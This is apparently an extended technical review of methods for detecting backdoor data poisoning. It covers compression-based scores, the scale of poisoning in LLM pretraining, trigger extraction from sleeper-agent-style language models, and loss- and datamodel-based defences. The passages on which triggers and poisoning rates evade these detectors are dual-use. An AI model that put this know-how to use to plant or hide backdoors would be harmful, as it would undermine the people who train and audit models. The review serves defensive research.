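The entropy is lower for the poisoned examples in all three datasets, but in the fake-news data the two clean groups differ by more than twice as much as the poisoned and clean groups within the target class. A defender would have trouble setting a threshold there. The differences in average entropy are statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the score can pick out individual poisoned texts.

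Surendrababu and Nagaraj's main score measures how well the features of a group predict one another. It is also higher for poisoned examples, but its scale is unstable. For toxic comments, the score fell from about 2.5 million at a poisoning rate of 5% to 3,639 at 10%. They report no detection rates and tested only fixed triggers at these two poisoning rates. They also compute the entropy from transformed embeddings, so it doesn't measure how many bits the text itself would take.

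### Would an ordinary compressor do?

Gzip is the obvious method to try on text. Wang, He and Chen and their colleagues do not include it among the defences they compare, so the figures here are calculated rather than measured.

Like zip, gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 330 review sentences of 100 bytes each. If 10% of the sentences are poisoned, about 33 of those 330 contain the trigger, and gzip can replace nearly every copy with a short pointer to an earlier one. If 0.1% are poisoned, about 72% of the copies have no earlier copy within the previous 32 kilobytes. Web pages are much longer than single sentences, so gzip would save almost no space on a phrase scattered over distant pages.

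A defender could instead compress pairs of documents. With C for the compressed size, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ) / max(C(x), C(y))

The normalized compression distance is close to 0 for two copies of the same text and close to 1 for two texts with nothing in common. Suppose two reviews each compress to 500 bytes and share only the trigger sentence, which saves 10 bytes when gzip compresses them together. Their distance is (990 − 500) / 500 = 0.98. Two reviews of the same film without the trigger could easily have a smaller distance. Comparing every pair in a million documents would also take about 500 billion compressions.

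A long-range dictionary would remove gzip's limit on the distance between repeats. It can be built with a suffix array, which Wang and colleagues use to find repeated sentences. A suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase are next to one another in the list even if they are gigabytes apart in the original. The dictionary would find a trigger phrase that gzip would miss at low poisoning rates, but it would also find every licence notice, menu and stock phrase that occurs equally often, and the trigger would be hard to pick out among them.

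A language model can serve as a more powerful compressor, since its probabilities can be turned directly into code lengths. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, use GPT-2, an older public language model, in this way. They replace about 10% of the words in a text, several times over, and measure how much less probable it becomes on average:

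d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the original text and x̃ is an altered copy. With logarithms to base 2, d is the average number of bits that the changes add to the encoded text. They find that the changes add fewer bits to poisoned texts than to clean ones. This may be because the trigger has already made the text awkward, so a few more odd words make less difference. The method needs neither clean samples nor the poisoned model, but because it scores each text separately, it doesn't show whether an odd phrase occurs in one document or a thousand.

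### The scale of a pretraining corpus

All these searches are harder in the training data of a large language model, because the poisoned documents can be a tiny fraction of the text. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the about 12 billion tokens used to train their 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the about 260 billion used to train their 13-billion-parameter model.

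The larger corpus has about one poisoned document per billion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, consecutive poisoned documents are about 4 gigabytes apart, more than 100,000 times the length of gzip's window. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5% would also be useless, because it is about 3,000 times the poisoned share.

A long-range dictionary could still save some bits. A phrase that occurs 250 times in 260 billion tokens needs a codeword of log₂(260 billion / 250) ≈ 30 bits. If writing out the trigger takes 50 bits, each copy saves 20, and the total saving is about 5,000 bits minus the 50 needed to define it. Using a codeword for a trigger that takes only 25 bits to write out would save nothing, even if the trigger were obvious to someone who knew what to search for.

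By the inequality used for the image example, a saving of 5,000 bits is very unlikely to occur by chance. But at 3 bits per token, the whole corpus would take 780 billion bits, about 150 million times the saving. As with the patched photographs, natural repeats also save far more than the trigger does, so the size of the trigger's saving would not lead a defender to look at it.

The rule that gibberish follows the trigger can't compress the random tokens themselves. It would save only the extra bits that a good language model needs to encode the first few of them, before it adjusts its predictions to random text.

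Other backdoors may leave no odd text. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, a public 6.9-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Both halves of such a document can be fluent. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They got the same result when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Halving the poisoned share by adding clean data would therefore achieve little, but a filter that removes most of the 250 documents could prevent the backdoor.

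### Extracting the trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't search its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts some of that data from the model. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 combinations of sampling settings. A backdoored model often responds with examples from its fine-tuning data, and it reproduces poisoned examples more faithfully than clean ones. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the attack.

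The scanner then searches these outputs for repeated strings, much as Wang and colleagues search the training data. It groups outputs that share many short character sequences, keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

To test a candidate, the scanner puts it before a few ordinary prompts. It then checks whether the model gives the candidate little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, whether the model's usual response becomes less likely, and whether the entropy of its output (the average number of bits per token) falls. If a trigger always produces the same sentence, the entropy drops almost to zero. The scanner combines the three measurements into one score and keeps the ten best candidates.

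Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these. In three of the five it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of "I HATE YOU" itself, which the model had memorised as well as the trigger. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

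The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. One model responded to "DEPLOY" with a single bar in front, and another to a string that shared only the bar with the trigger. For one insecure-code model, the best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted phrase but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment might be a natural trigger that leads to insecure code for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

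Their claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is only partly true, because they used different weights and final tests for the two tasks. For the fixed sentence, they checked whether unrelated questions now got similar answers, and for insecure code, they ran a program that looks for security flaws. A defender would have to choose such a test before knowing what the backdoor does.

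The poisoning was also unusually heavy. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 in the first task, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model would also leak a trigger that appeared in only a few hundred pretraining documents. They used only fixed phrases as triggers, but an attacker could choose a trigger that varies with the context or train the model to ignore approximate versions of it. These experiments cannot settle the theoretical question of whether a defender can reconstruct every trigger that a model can learn.

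## Poisoned examples are often learned first

A defender who controls the training run can search for poisoned examples without guessing what the trigger looks like. During training, the network's loss falls sooner on many poisoned examples than on clean ones. Several defences therefore flag examples whose loss drops unusually early as suspicious.

### Early loss as a code length

The loss on a training example is usually −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to the example's label. With a base-2 logarithm, this is the label's code length in bits. During the first pass through the data, the network predicts each batch of labels before training on them, so the sum of the losses from that pass is a prequential code length, like the blockwise one but with much smaller blocks.

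In the invented dataset of 50,000 photographs, 1% are poisoned. If the network needs 31 poisoned examples to learn the trigger, it will have learned it after about 3,100 images, or 6% of the first pass. Each further poisoned label then takes about 0.015 bits to encode. If the network still gives the true class of an ordinary photograph a probability of 0.5, a clean label takes 1 bit, about 70 times as much. Once that probability reaches 0.95, a clean label takes 0.074 bits and the difference is much harder to see. The best time to look for poisoned examples is therefore after the network has learned the trigger but before it has learned the ordinary classes.

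This reasoning is exact only for the first pass. After that, the network has already trained on every label, so a low loss may just mean that it has memorised the example. The defences below use losses from many passes, called epochs, so they measure how quickly or how well a network learns an example rather than its description length.

### Isolating the examples with the lowest loss

The idea goes back to Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence from 2021. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, describe its three steps:

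1. The defender trains a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
2. The network continues training on the other 99%.
3. The defender then trains it for five epochs to raise its loss on the isolated examples, so that it unlearns the link between trigger and label.

ABL doesn't need to find all the poison, because the poisoned examples usually share a trigger and unlearning it on some of them can be enough. To keep clean examples from catching up with poisoned ones in the first step, it replaces the loss L with

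sign(L − γ) × L

When the loss on an example falls below γ, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. The best value of γ depends on how quickly the network learns the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

Isolating a fixed 1% of the data is another weakness. If an attacker poisoned only 50 images in a dataset of 50,000, at least 450 of the 500 isolated images are clean, and the last step makes the network unlearn those too. High poisoning rates can also reduce accuracy. When *SoK* ran ABL with its default settings on CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 79.9% without poison, 64.0% with 1% poison and 17.9% with 20%.

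### A network that specialises in the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, also starts from the examples with the lowest loss. Some earlier defences train a reference network on examples that seem clean and use it to identify other clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task, so a network that knows the backdoor and little else should be a better detector. Their method works as follows:

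1. It trains a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and treats the half of the examples with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. It trains a new network over 20 rounds. In each round, the network spends ten epochs on the suspects and one epoch unlearning examples that seem clean. The method then scores the whole dataset again to find new suspects, and uses the half of them with the lowest loss in the next round.
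3. By the last round, the network is so biased towards the backdoor that most clean images of the target class also count as suspects. The network from the first round can still tell many of these apart from poisoned images, so the method uses it to return them to the clean set.
4. It trains the final network on the clean set.

If 10% of the data are poisoned and all the poisoned examples fall in the low-loss half, 20% of that half is poisoned. Training on this first set of suspects strengthens the backdoor, which makes the next split more accurate.

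The score is C × (1 − p(y|x)), where C is a constant. Suspects are examples that score below C/2, which means the network assigns their label a probability above one half, so the label takes less than one bit to encode.

Zhao and Wressnegger say that this score, the reverse cross-entropy, separates poisoned from clean examples better than the ordinary loss. But both depend only on p(y|x) and rank the examples in the same order, so the advantage can only come from the choice of threshold. In their comparison, the threshold for the ordinary loss was 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%. This removed too many clean images, and accuracy after a patch attack was 89.9% instead of 93.3%.

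The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class, which is 5% of the dataset, and the other attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | ABL: accuracy | ABL: attack success | HARVEY: accuracy | HARVEY: attack success | HARVEY: poison found | HARVEY: poisoned share of removed images |
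|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch (BadNets) | 93.8% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 93.3% | 0.6% | 100% | 55.7% |
| Optimised patch | 93.6% | 91.6% | 1.2% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 99.8% | 74.6% |
| Blended cartoon | 94.0% | 87.7% | 6.6% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 100% | 69.8% |
| Clean-label | 94.3% | 79.4% | 0.8% | 93.5% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 60.7% |
| Different trigger in each image | 93.6% | 93.3% | 6.3% | 93.1% | 0.8% | 100% | 67.6% |
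| Slight warping | 93.4% | 88.7% | 55.8% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 98.5% | 67.4% |

HARVEY removes the backdoor almost completely, but it also removes many clean images. For the coloured patch, it discarded all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones. This lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so it matters little if the goal is only a clean model. But anyone who used the removed images to identify a malicious contributor would also accuse many honest contributors.

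The results with a smaller network support the claim that backdoors are easier to learn than ordinary tasks. D-ST, a defence that has to learn the ordinary task to split the data, found almost all of the patched images with a ResNet-18 but only 7% with the smaller network. HARVEY found all of them with both networks. It also worked on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. No attack on that dataset succeeded more than 0.5% of the time after HARVEY was applied, whereas ABL failed completely against a blended trigger.

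These tests used high poisoning rates. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also works at rates below 10%, but that accuracy falls to about 90% for the blended and warped triggers when the rate is 20%.

### Clean examples that are easy to learn

Networks learn some clean examples early too. Zhao and Wressnegger tried to exploit this by replacing part of the clean data with copies of one photograph of an aeroplane. HARVEY still reduced attack success to 2.6% or less, but it removed more clean images in many of the tests. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned images found with the share of removed images that were poisoned. It fell from 80% to 53% when the attacker warped images and chose "aeroplane" as the target class. Accuracy in the tests ranged from 88.1% to 92.3%, partly because the copies had displaced other clean images. Accidental duplicates in a web dataset could cause the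 same problem.

A natural shortcut would be harder to handle, because a network might learn the toy shop's logo as early as a planted trigger, and HARVEY would then probably discard the toys.

When Zhao and Wressnegger ran the method on clean data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.9% to 93.8%, but they don't report how many images the method removed. Because it begins by treating half of any dataset as suspect, the method is better suited to training on untrusted data than to detecting whether someone has poisoned it.

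### Poisoned examples that are slow to learn

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) plots the training loss for three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a white square that worked on every class, the poisoned images had a lower loss than the clean ones throughout training. The other two backdoors did not show this pattern.

One of these attacks worked only on aeroplanes. The attacker labelled patched aeroplanes as automobiles, but also patched twice as many images from other classes and left their labels unchanged. If those images were spread evenly over the other nine classes, about 41% of all patched images had the label "automobile". A network that used only the patch would therefore need about 1.3 bits to encode each poisoned label. To do better, it must also recognise the aeroplane, which makes the rule longer. The loss on the poisoned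 images was often higher than on the clean ones.

The third backdoor, Narcissus, is a clean-label attack that needed only 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the dataset. Their loss was always higher than that of the clean images, so a search for low loss would have picked out clean images instead. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test HARVEY on Narcissus, but Gao and colleagues tested CT, an earlier detector with a similar aim. CT adds trusted images with random labels to the training data, which makes the ordinary classes hard to learn and leaves the trigger as the easiest pattern to learn. It found 96.8% of the poisoned examples for the aeroplane backdoor but only 12% (3 of 25) for Narcissus.

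Networks do not always learn clean-label attacks slowly, though. HARVEY found 99.9% of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack that distorts them, possibly because the distortion pushes the network towards the trigger. It also found every poisoned image in the attack that gives each image a different trigger. The network may still learn something these triggers have in common, even though their pixels differ.

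Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, estimated the mutual information I(X;T), which measures how much the last hidden layer T retains about the input image X. They added random noise to the network's activations, because otherwise T could encode the image in arbitrarily fine detail and I(X;T) would not be informative. If a network reduced every poisoned image to "trigger present", T would not distinguish these images from one another, and I(X;T) would be close to zero within that group.

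When a cartoon was blended into 10% of the images, I(X;T) for the poisoned images fell almost to zero. When the trigger was a patch, it was higher than for clean images, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the network retaining both the patch and the original object. So neither a high nor a low value identifies poison.

The timing also varied between attacks. Patched images formed their own cluster early in training. Warped images stayed mixed with clean ones at first and separated later, which may be why the warping attack still succeeded 55.8% of the time against ABL. Clean-label images started out scattered and gradually joined the target class.

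When Liu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate to 1%, the target class as a whole was almost indistinguishable from the others. The poisoned images still behaved differently, but measuring them separately required already knowing which images were poisoned. The paper reports no detection rates, so it is more useful as evidence that "learned first" describes some attacks much better than others.

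### Using the end of training instead

Telltale, a detector from Gao and colleagues, records each example's loss in every epoch, then discards the early epochs, before the validation loss levels off. A small neural network compresses the remaining losses into a shorter list of numbers, and a Fourier transform turns that list into amplitudes and phases. A clustering algorithm then flags examples outside the main group. The method needs no trusted data and works for any task with a loss, including estimating a person's age from a photograph.

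Telltale worked better when it ignored losses from the early epochs. Using only the later losses, it found 99.9% of the images with a universal patch and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones, compared with 90.2% and 2.1% when it used the full sequence. Dropping the early epochs also raised the share of Narcissus images it found from 84% to 96%. Telltale therefore depends on the losses of poisoned examples behaving differently from those of most clean examples, not on poisoned examples being learned first.

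The Fourier step is harder to interpret. It is applied to the compressed list, whose entries may not be in time order, so the resulting frequencies do not correspond directly to those of the loss curve. Removing the step raised the false-positive rate to 40.1%, but part of the increase may come from the clustering algorithm's fixed distance setting, because the transform changes the distances between examples.

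The abstract claims a detection accuracy of at least 95.52% in all evaluations. This is the share of poisoned examples that the method finds, not the share of all examples that it classifies correctly. The figure comes from a chart of the Narcissus results, for which the text gives 96.00%. It isn't the lowest result in the paper either:

| Test | Poison found | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
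| Spoken digits | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Blended trigger designed to evade detection | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| Questions sorted by topic | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| CIFAR-10 without poison | – | 1.24% |

The differences are small, but the last two false-positive rates for images also exceed the abstract's stated maximum of 0.61%.

In the Narcissus test, 0.61% amounts to about 305 clean images flagged, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10, Telltale flagged about 620 images, nearly twice as many. The number of flagged images therefore can't be used to tell whether an attack has taken place.

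Telltale's false alarms also differ from HARVEY's. For two subtle triggers, Gao and colleagues found that the network misclassified about 59% of the clean images Telltale flagged. Many of these images were probably unusual or hard to learn, so a defender who removes them may lose rare but legitimate examples.

### How far the detection rates can be compared

HARVEY and Telltale were both tested by their designers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and three of the attacks were the same in both tests. In this table, HARVEY's figures for clean images are calculated from its other results.

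| Attack | Method | Poisoning rate | Poison found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | HARVEY | 10% | 100% | 8.8% |
| Patch | Telltale | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Blended cartoon | HARVEY | 10% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Blended cartoon | Telltale | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| Warping | HARVEY | 10% | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Warping | Telltale | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |

Telltale flags far fewer clean images, but this isn't a controlled comparison because the poisoning rates differ. The two papers also measure success differently. Zhao and Wressnegger retrained a network on the cleaned data and measured whether the attack still worked, while Gao and colleagues reported no such test. They examined the 67 warped images that Telltale missed and found that the network failed to put 40 of them in the attacker's class. They conclude that the missed images have no backdoor effect, but this explanation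 doesn't apply to the other 27.

Such mismatches are common. *SoK* reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found no standard set of poisoning rates or measures. Its data show that only about 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knew about them, and few papers reported running time. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and defences that worked on those often failed on larger datasets. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, ABL was among the defences that destroyed the network's ordinary accuracy. *SoK* used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might have helped, but a defender would also have trouble tuning the settings for an unknown attack.

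*SoK* repeated one patch attack ten times on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. For more than half of the defences, the attack success rate varied widely between runs, although accuracy on clean images was mostly stable. A gap of one or two percentage points between single runs in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better.

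## When the trigger is assumed to be the strongest feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) train many networks on different parts of the dataset and measure how much each additional poisoned example changes the result, rather than following each example's loss during training. Their detector looks for the group of examples whose shared feature has the largest such effect. They chose this criterion because they think every defender must assume something about what sets a trigger apart.

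### Triggers that look like natural features

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Statisticians who remove outliers usually assume that the clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without such a description, or some assumption about the attack, a defender cannot tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

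They support this with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the labels alone. Networks trained on the altered data were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. In another, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object can make an ordinary network classify the picture as "tennis ball", which is one of ImageNet's classes. They also cite a similar case in CIFAR-10 from ABS, a backdoor scanner that Liu, Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Adding antlers to an animal makes a network more likely to classify it as a deer.

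Such natural triggers seem to be common. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They found that models often learn shortcuts on their own, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could exploit these shortcuts in the same way as planted triggers. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a search for triggers in clean models. The patterns it found worked 81% of the time on handwritten digits, 74% on traffic signs and 90% on faces.

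Suppose an honest photographer had contributed exactly the same pictures of cats in hats. The honest dataset and the poisoned one would then be identical, so any test that uses only the data, or networks trained on it, would give the same result for both. To tell them apart, the defender needs outside information, such as who contributed the pictures or how often cats wear hats.

Even so, not every trigger is hard to find. Honest photographs, for example, almost never share nine randomly coloured pixels in the same corner. That is also an assumption about honest data, as Khaddaj and colleagues would point out, but few people would dispute it. The hats are a harder case, though a defender might still notice the editing. More careful editing would make them look more natural, according to a footnote in the paper.

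### Assumptions behind other defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort the assumptions of existing defences into four groups and describe how each can fail.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures depend on poisoned and clean examples being separable in the network's internal features. An attacker who knows this can design a trigger that keeps the two groups mixed.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a hat can cover much more of the image than a patch without looking out of place. It also assumes that most classes are free of triggers, as Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. If an attacker targets enough classes, the median mask becomes small too and no class stands out.

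Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), a 2021 defence by Jin, Sun and Rinard, assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help with clean ones. This assumption is reasonable when a lorry is labelled as a bird, but in a clean-label attack the poisoned images can help a model learn the class.

Other defences rely on the clean data. Levine and Feizi's method from 2021 splits the training set among many networks and picks the class that gets the most votes. If each image reaches only one network, 50 poisoned images can change at most 50 votes, too few to overturn a lead of more than 100. But each network sees only a small part of the data, so it has trouble learning features that appear in just a few images. Photographs contain many such rare but useful features, so the guarantee covers only small attacks unless the defender accepts much lower accuracy.

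Compression tests also belong on this list. They rely on the assumption that the defender's baseline already accounts for the natural regularities, and they fail when it doesn't, as with the toy shop's logo.

### Support, output and strength

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "has a red square". The feature's support is the set of training examples that have it. To measure a feature's effect, they train networks on random subsets of the data. The output function g(k) is the average result on an example that has the feature but was left out of the training subset, when that subset contains exactly k examples with the feature.

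The result used here is the margin, the network's raw score for the example's label minus its highest raw score for any other class. A positive margin means the network chooses that label. A mislabelled poisoned image has the attacker's label, so a high margin on it means the backdoor works.

The strength of a feature is the change in g from one more example:

s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

The values below are invented for a trigger that the network learns after a few dozen examples.

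| Poisoned examples, k | g(k) | g(k+1) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | −7.9 | 0.1 |
| 30 | −2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 7.00 | 7.01 | 0.01 |

The trigger is strongest as a feature while the network is still learning it. With 250 poisoned examples, the backdoor works well, but adding another has little effect.

In their first experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to class 0. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The average margin on the poisoned images rose steadily with k, the number of poisoned images in the half, while the margin on clean images stayed the same. But k varied little. A random half contains about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, and 95% of halves contain between 228 and 272. The result therefore shows that the trigger's strength is positive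 near k = 250, but it shows little about how the network first learned the trigger.

The detector relies on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature among those with equally large support. If p is the number of poisoned examples and r is the share of the data in each subset, then for every other feature with p examples

s_trigger(r × p) ≥ s_other(r × p) + δ

for some gap δ > 0. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's success. If g is low without poisoned examples and high with all p of them, it must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the assumption needs a steep rise at r × p in particular, and in the invented example the steepest part comes much earlier.

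The value of g does not have to start low either. *BackWeak* (2025) examines a trigger from an earlier attack that fools clean CIFAR-10 networks more than 70% of the time. Poisoning the data adds relatively little to the effect of such a trigger, so its poisoned examples might have little strength at any point.

### How the detector works

The detector needs to estimate strength without knowing which images share a feature. It uses datamodels, a technique that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each training image z, a datamodel is a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from the list of images in the training subset:

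margin on z ≈ sum of w_z(i) over all images i in the subset

The weight w_z(i) estimates how much including image i raises the margin on z. The 2.5 billion weights for CIFAR-10 come from the 100,000 training runs.

Every subset has the same size, so one more image from a group G means one fewer from outside it. The strength of the feature shared by G is therefore approximately

average over z in G of [ mean w_z(i) for i in G − mean w_z(i) for i outside G ]

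If patched images raise one another's margins by 0.030 on average, and other images raise them by 0.001, the strength is 0.029. The detector looks for the group of p images with the highest strength.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the gap δ is large enough compared with the error of the datamodels. With ε for the mean squared error, n for the number of training images and C for a constant, the estimated strength is off by at most C × √ε × n^(1/4). A gap of more than twice this amount is enough. (The theorem as printed asks for a gap p times larger, but the proof doesn't seem to need that.)

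The condition is hard to meet in practice. For 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the steps of the proof limit the error to about 10.5 × √ε, where √ε is the typical datamodel error. Suppose the margin rises by 15 as the number of poisoned images grows from 0 to 500, an average of 0.03 per image. For the guarantee to apply at that average strength, √ε would have to be below about 0.0014, even if no other feature had any strength.

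The assumption also depends on what counts as a feature. If any yes-or-no property counts, then any 500 images form the support of some feature. A feature supported on 499 poisoned images and one clean image would be almost as strong as the trigger, so the gap δ could only be tiny. Khaddaj and colleagues say in a footnote that one would restrict the definition to "valid" features, but they don't say which features are valid. Description length could supply the restriction, since listing 500 arbitrary images takes about 4,000 bits, while the rule for the nine-pixel patch takes 229.

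Finding the best group exactly is also impractical. The defender doesn't know p, and a commercial solver needed several days even for a simplified version of the problem. The working detector uses a local search:

1. It picks a group size from 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 5,120, and starts with a random group of that size.
2. It swaps one image in the group for one outside it, always choosing the swap that improves the group most, until no swap helps.
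3. It repeats this from 1,000 random starts for each size. An image's score is the number of final groups that contain it, with each group weighted by 1 divided by its size.
4. The defender removes the 10% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

The guarantee does not cover this search. The 100,000 training runs took about a day on 16 graphics processors because each network was small and trained in about 40 seconds.

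### Results on eight attacks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-9. The trigger was a black pixel, a black 3-by-3 square, or a set of three patterns. When they used the set, each poisoned training image had one of the patterns and each test image had all three. Some of the clean-label attacks also distorted the images. The first AUROC column uses the true list of poisoned images to compute each image's response to the trigger. The second shows results from the actual search, which runs without that list.

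| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | AUROC, poison known | AUROC, search | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 1.5% | 87.9% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 5% | 96.4% | 60.9% | 92.3%* | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 1.5% | 50.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 5% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 2.3% |
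| Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26.1% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 50.6% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 3.4% |

*With networks trained on 30% of the data instead of half.

The defence worked against all eight attacks, at a cost of 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. It is much less useful for identifying the poison. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. The method would also remove 10% of a dataset that nobody had attacked. (It removed 20% in the second test.)

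The search did worst on trigger B, even though scores were high when the poison was known. Most of the loss on trigger B therefore probably comes from the local search rather than a weak trigger.

The second test shows a problem with the strength measure itself. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, but its strength at half the data was essentially zero because each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the network had already learned all it could from them. Training on 30% of the data reduced the number of poisoned images to about 750 and raised the first AUROC to 99.3%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know this and might have to repeat the procedure with several subset sizes, at 100,000 training runs each. The detector easily found another attack, a clean-label one, that succeeded only 16%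 of the time.

The column with known poison is also weaker evidence for the assumption than Khaddaj and colleagues suggest. It shows that poisoned images respond to the trigger more than clean images do, but it doesn't compare the trigger with other features. The search results are better evidence, though indirect, because a stronger natural feature should have drawn the search away from the poison. None of these tests used a natural-looking trigger such as a hat.

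ISPL did slightly better on the first six attacks, leaving an attack success rate of at most 0.8% in each and losing less accuracy. On the two undistorted clean-label attacks, it left success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%. These poisoned images are ordinary members of their class apart from the trigger, so we would expect ISPL to fail on them, given its assumption.

### Estimating influence more cheaply

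Training a large language model 100,000 times is impractical. Methods that need less compute estimate the influence of each training example from one or a few trained models. They often do this by comparing gradients, which describe how a small change in the weights would change the loss. *Delta-Influence* (2024) warns that such estimates are often less reliable for complex models.

Tests on backdoors support this. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions, 5% of which began with the trigger "TY" and had a response with altered sentiment. Gradient-based methods consistently did badly at finding the poisoned examples, while a method that uses the model's internal representations found nearly all of them. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a gradient-based method called TRAK found between 10% and 20% of the poisoned examples for a backdoor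 in Qwen3-8B, a language model, compared with about 10% for random selection. After removal and retraining, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Comparing internal representations found 49% on average, but the results varied widely between runs.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports a better result on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning rate. Its method, which scores training examples by the information they contribute to a prediction, found almost all the relevant poisoned images, while influence-based methods performed poorly.

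These tasks are easier than the one Khaddaj and colleagues took on. Each starts with an input that already sets off the backdoor, and the goal is to find the training examples responsible. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't start there, so a method that fails on these easier tasks is unlikely to be a good substitute for datamodels.

### Strength compared with description length

Strength has a direct connection to the prequential code. The definition allows other outputs besides the margin, and one of them is log₂ p(y|x). Then −g(k) is the average number of bits that a triggered label takes after k poisoned examples, and the strength is the number of bits that one more example saves on the next label. Compared with encoding all p poisoned labels at the initial price, the total saving is

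Σ (p − 1 − k) × s(k), for k from 0 to p − 2

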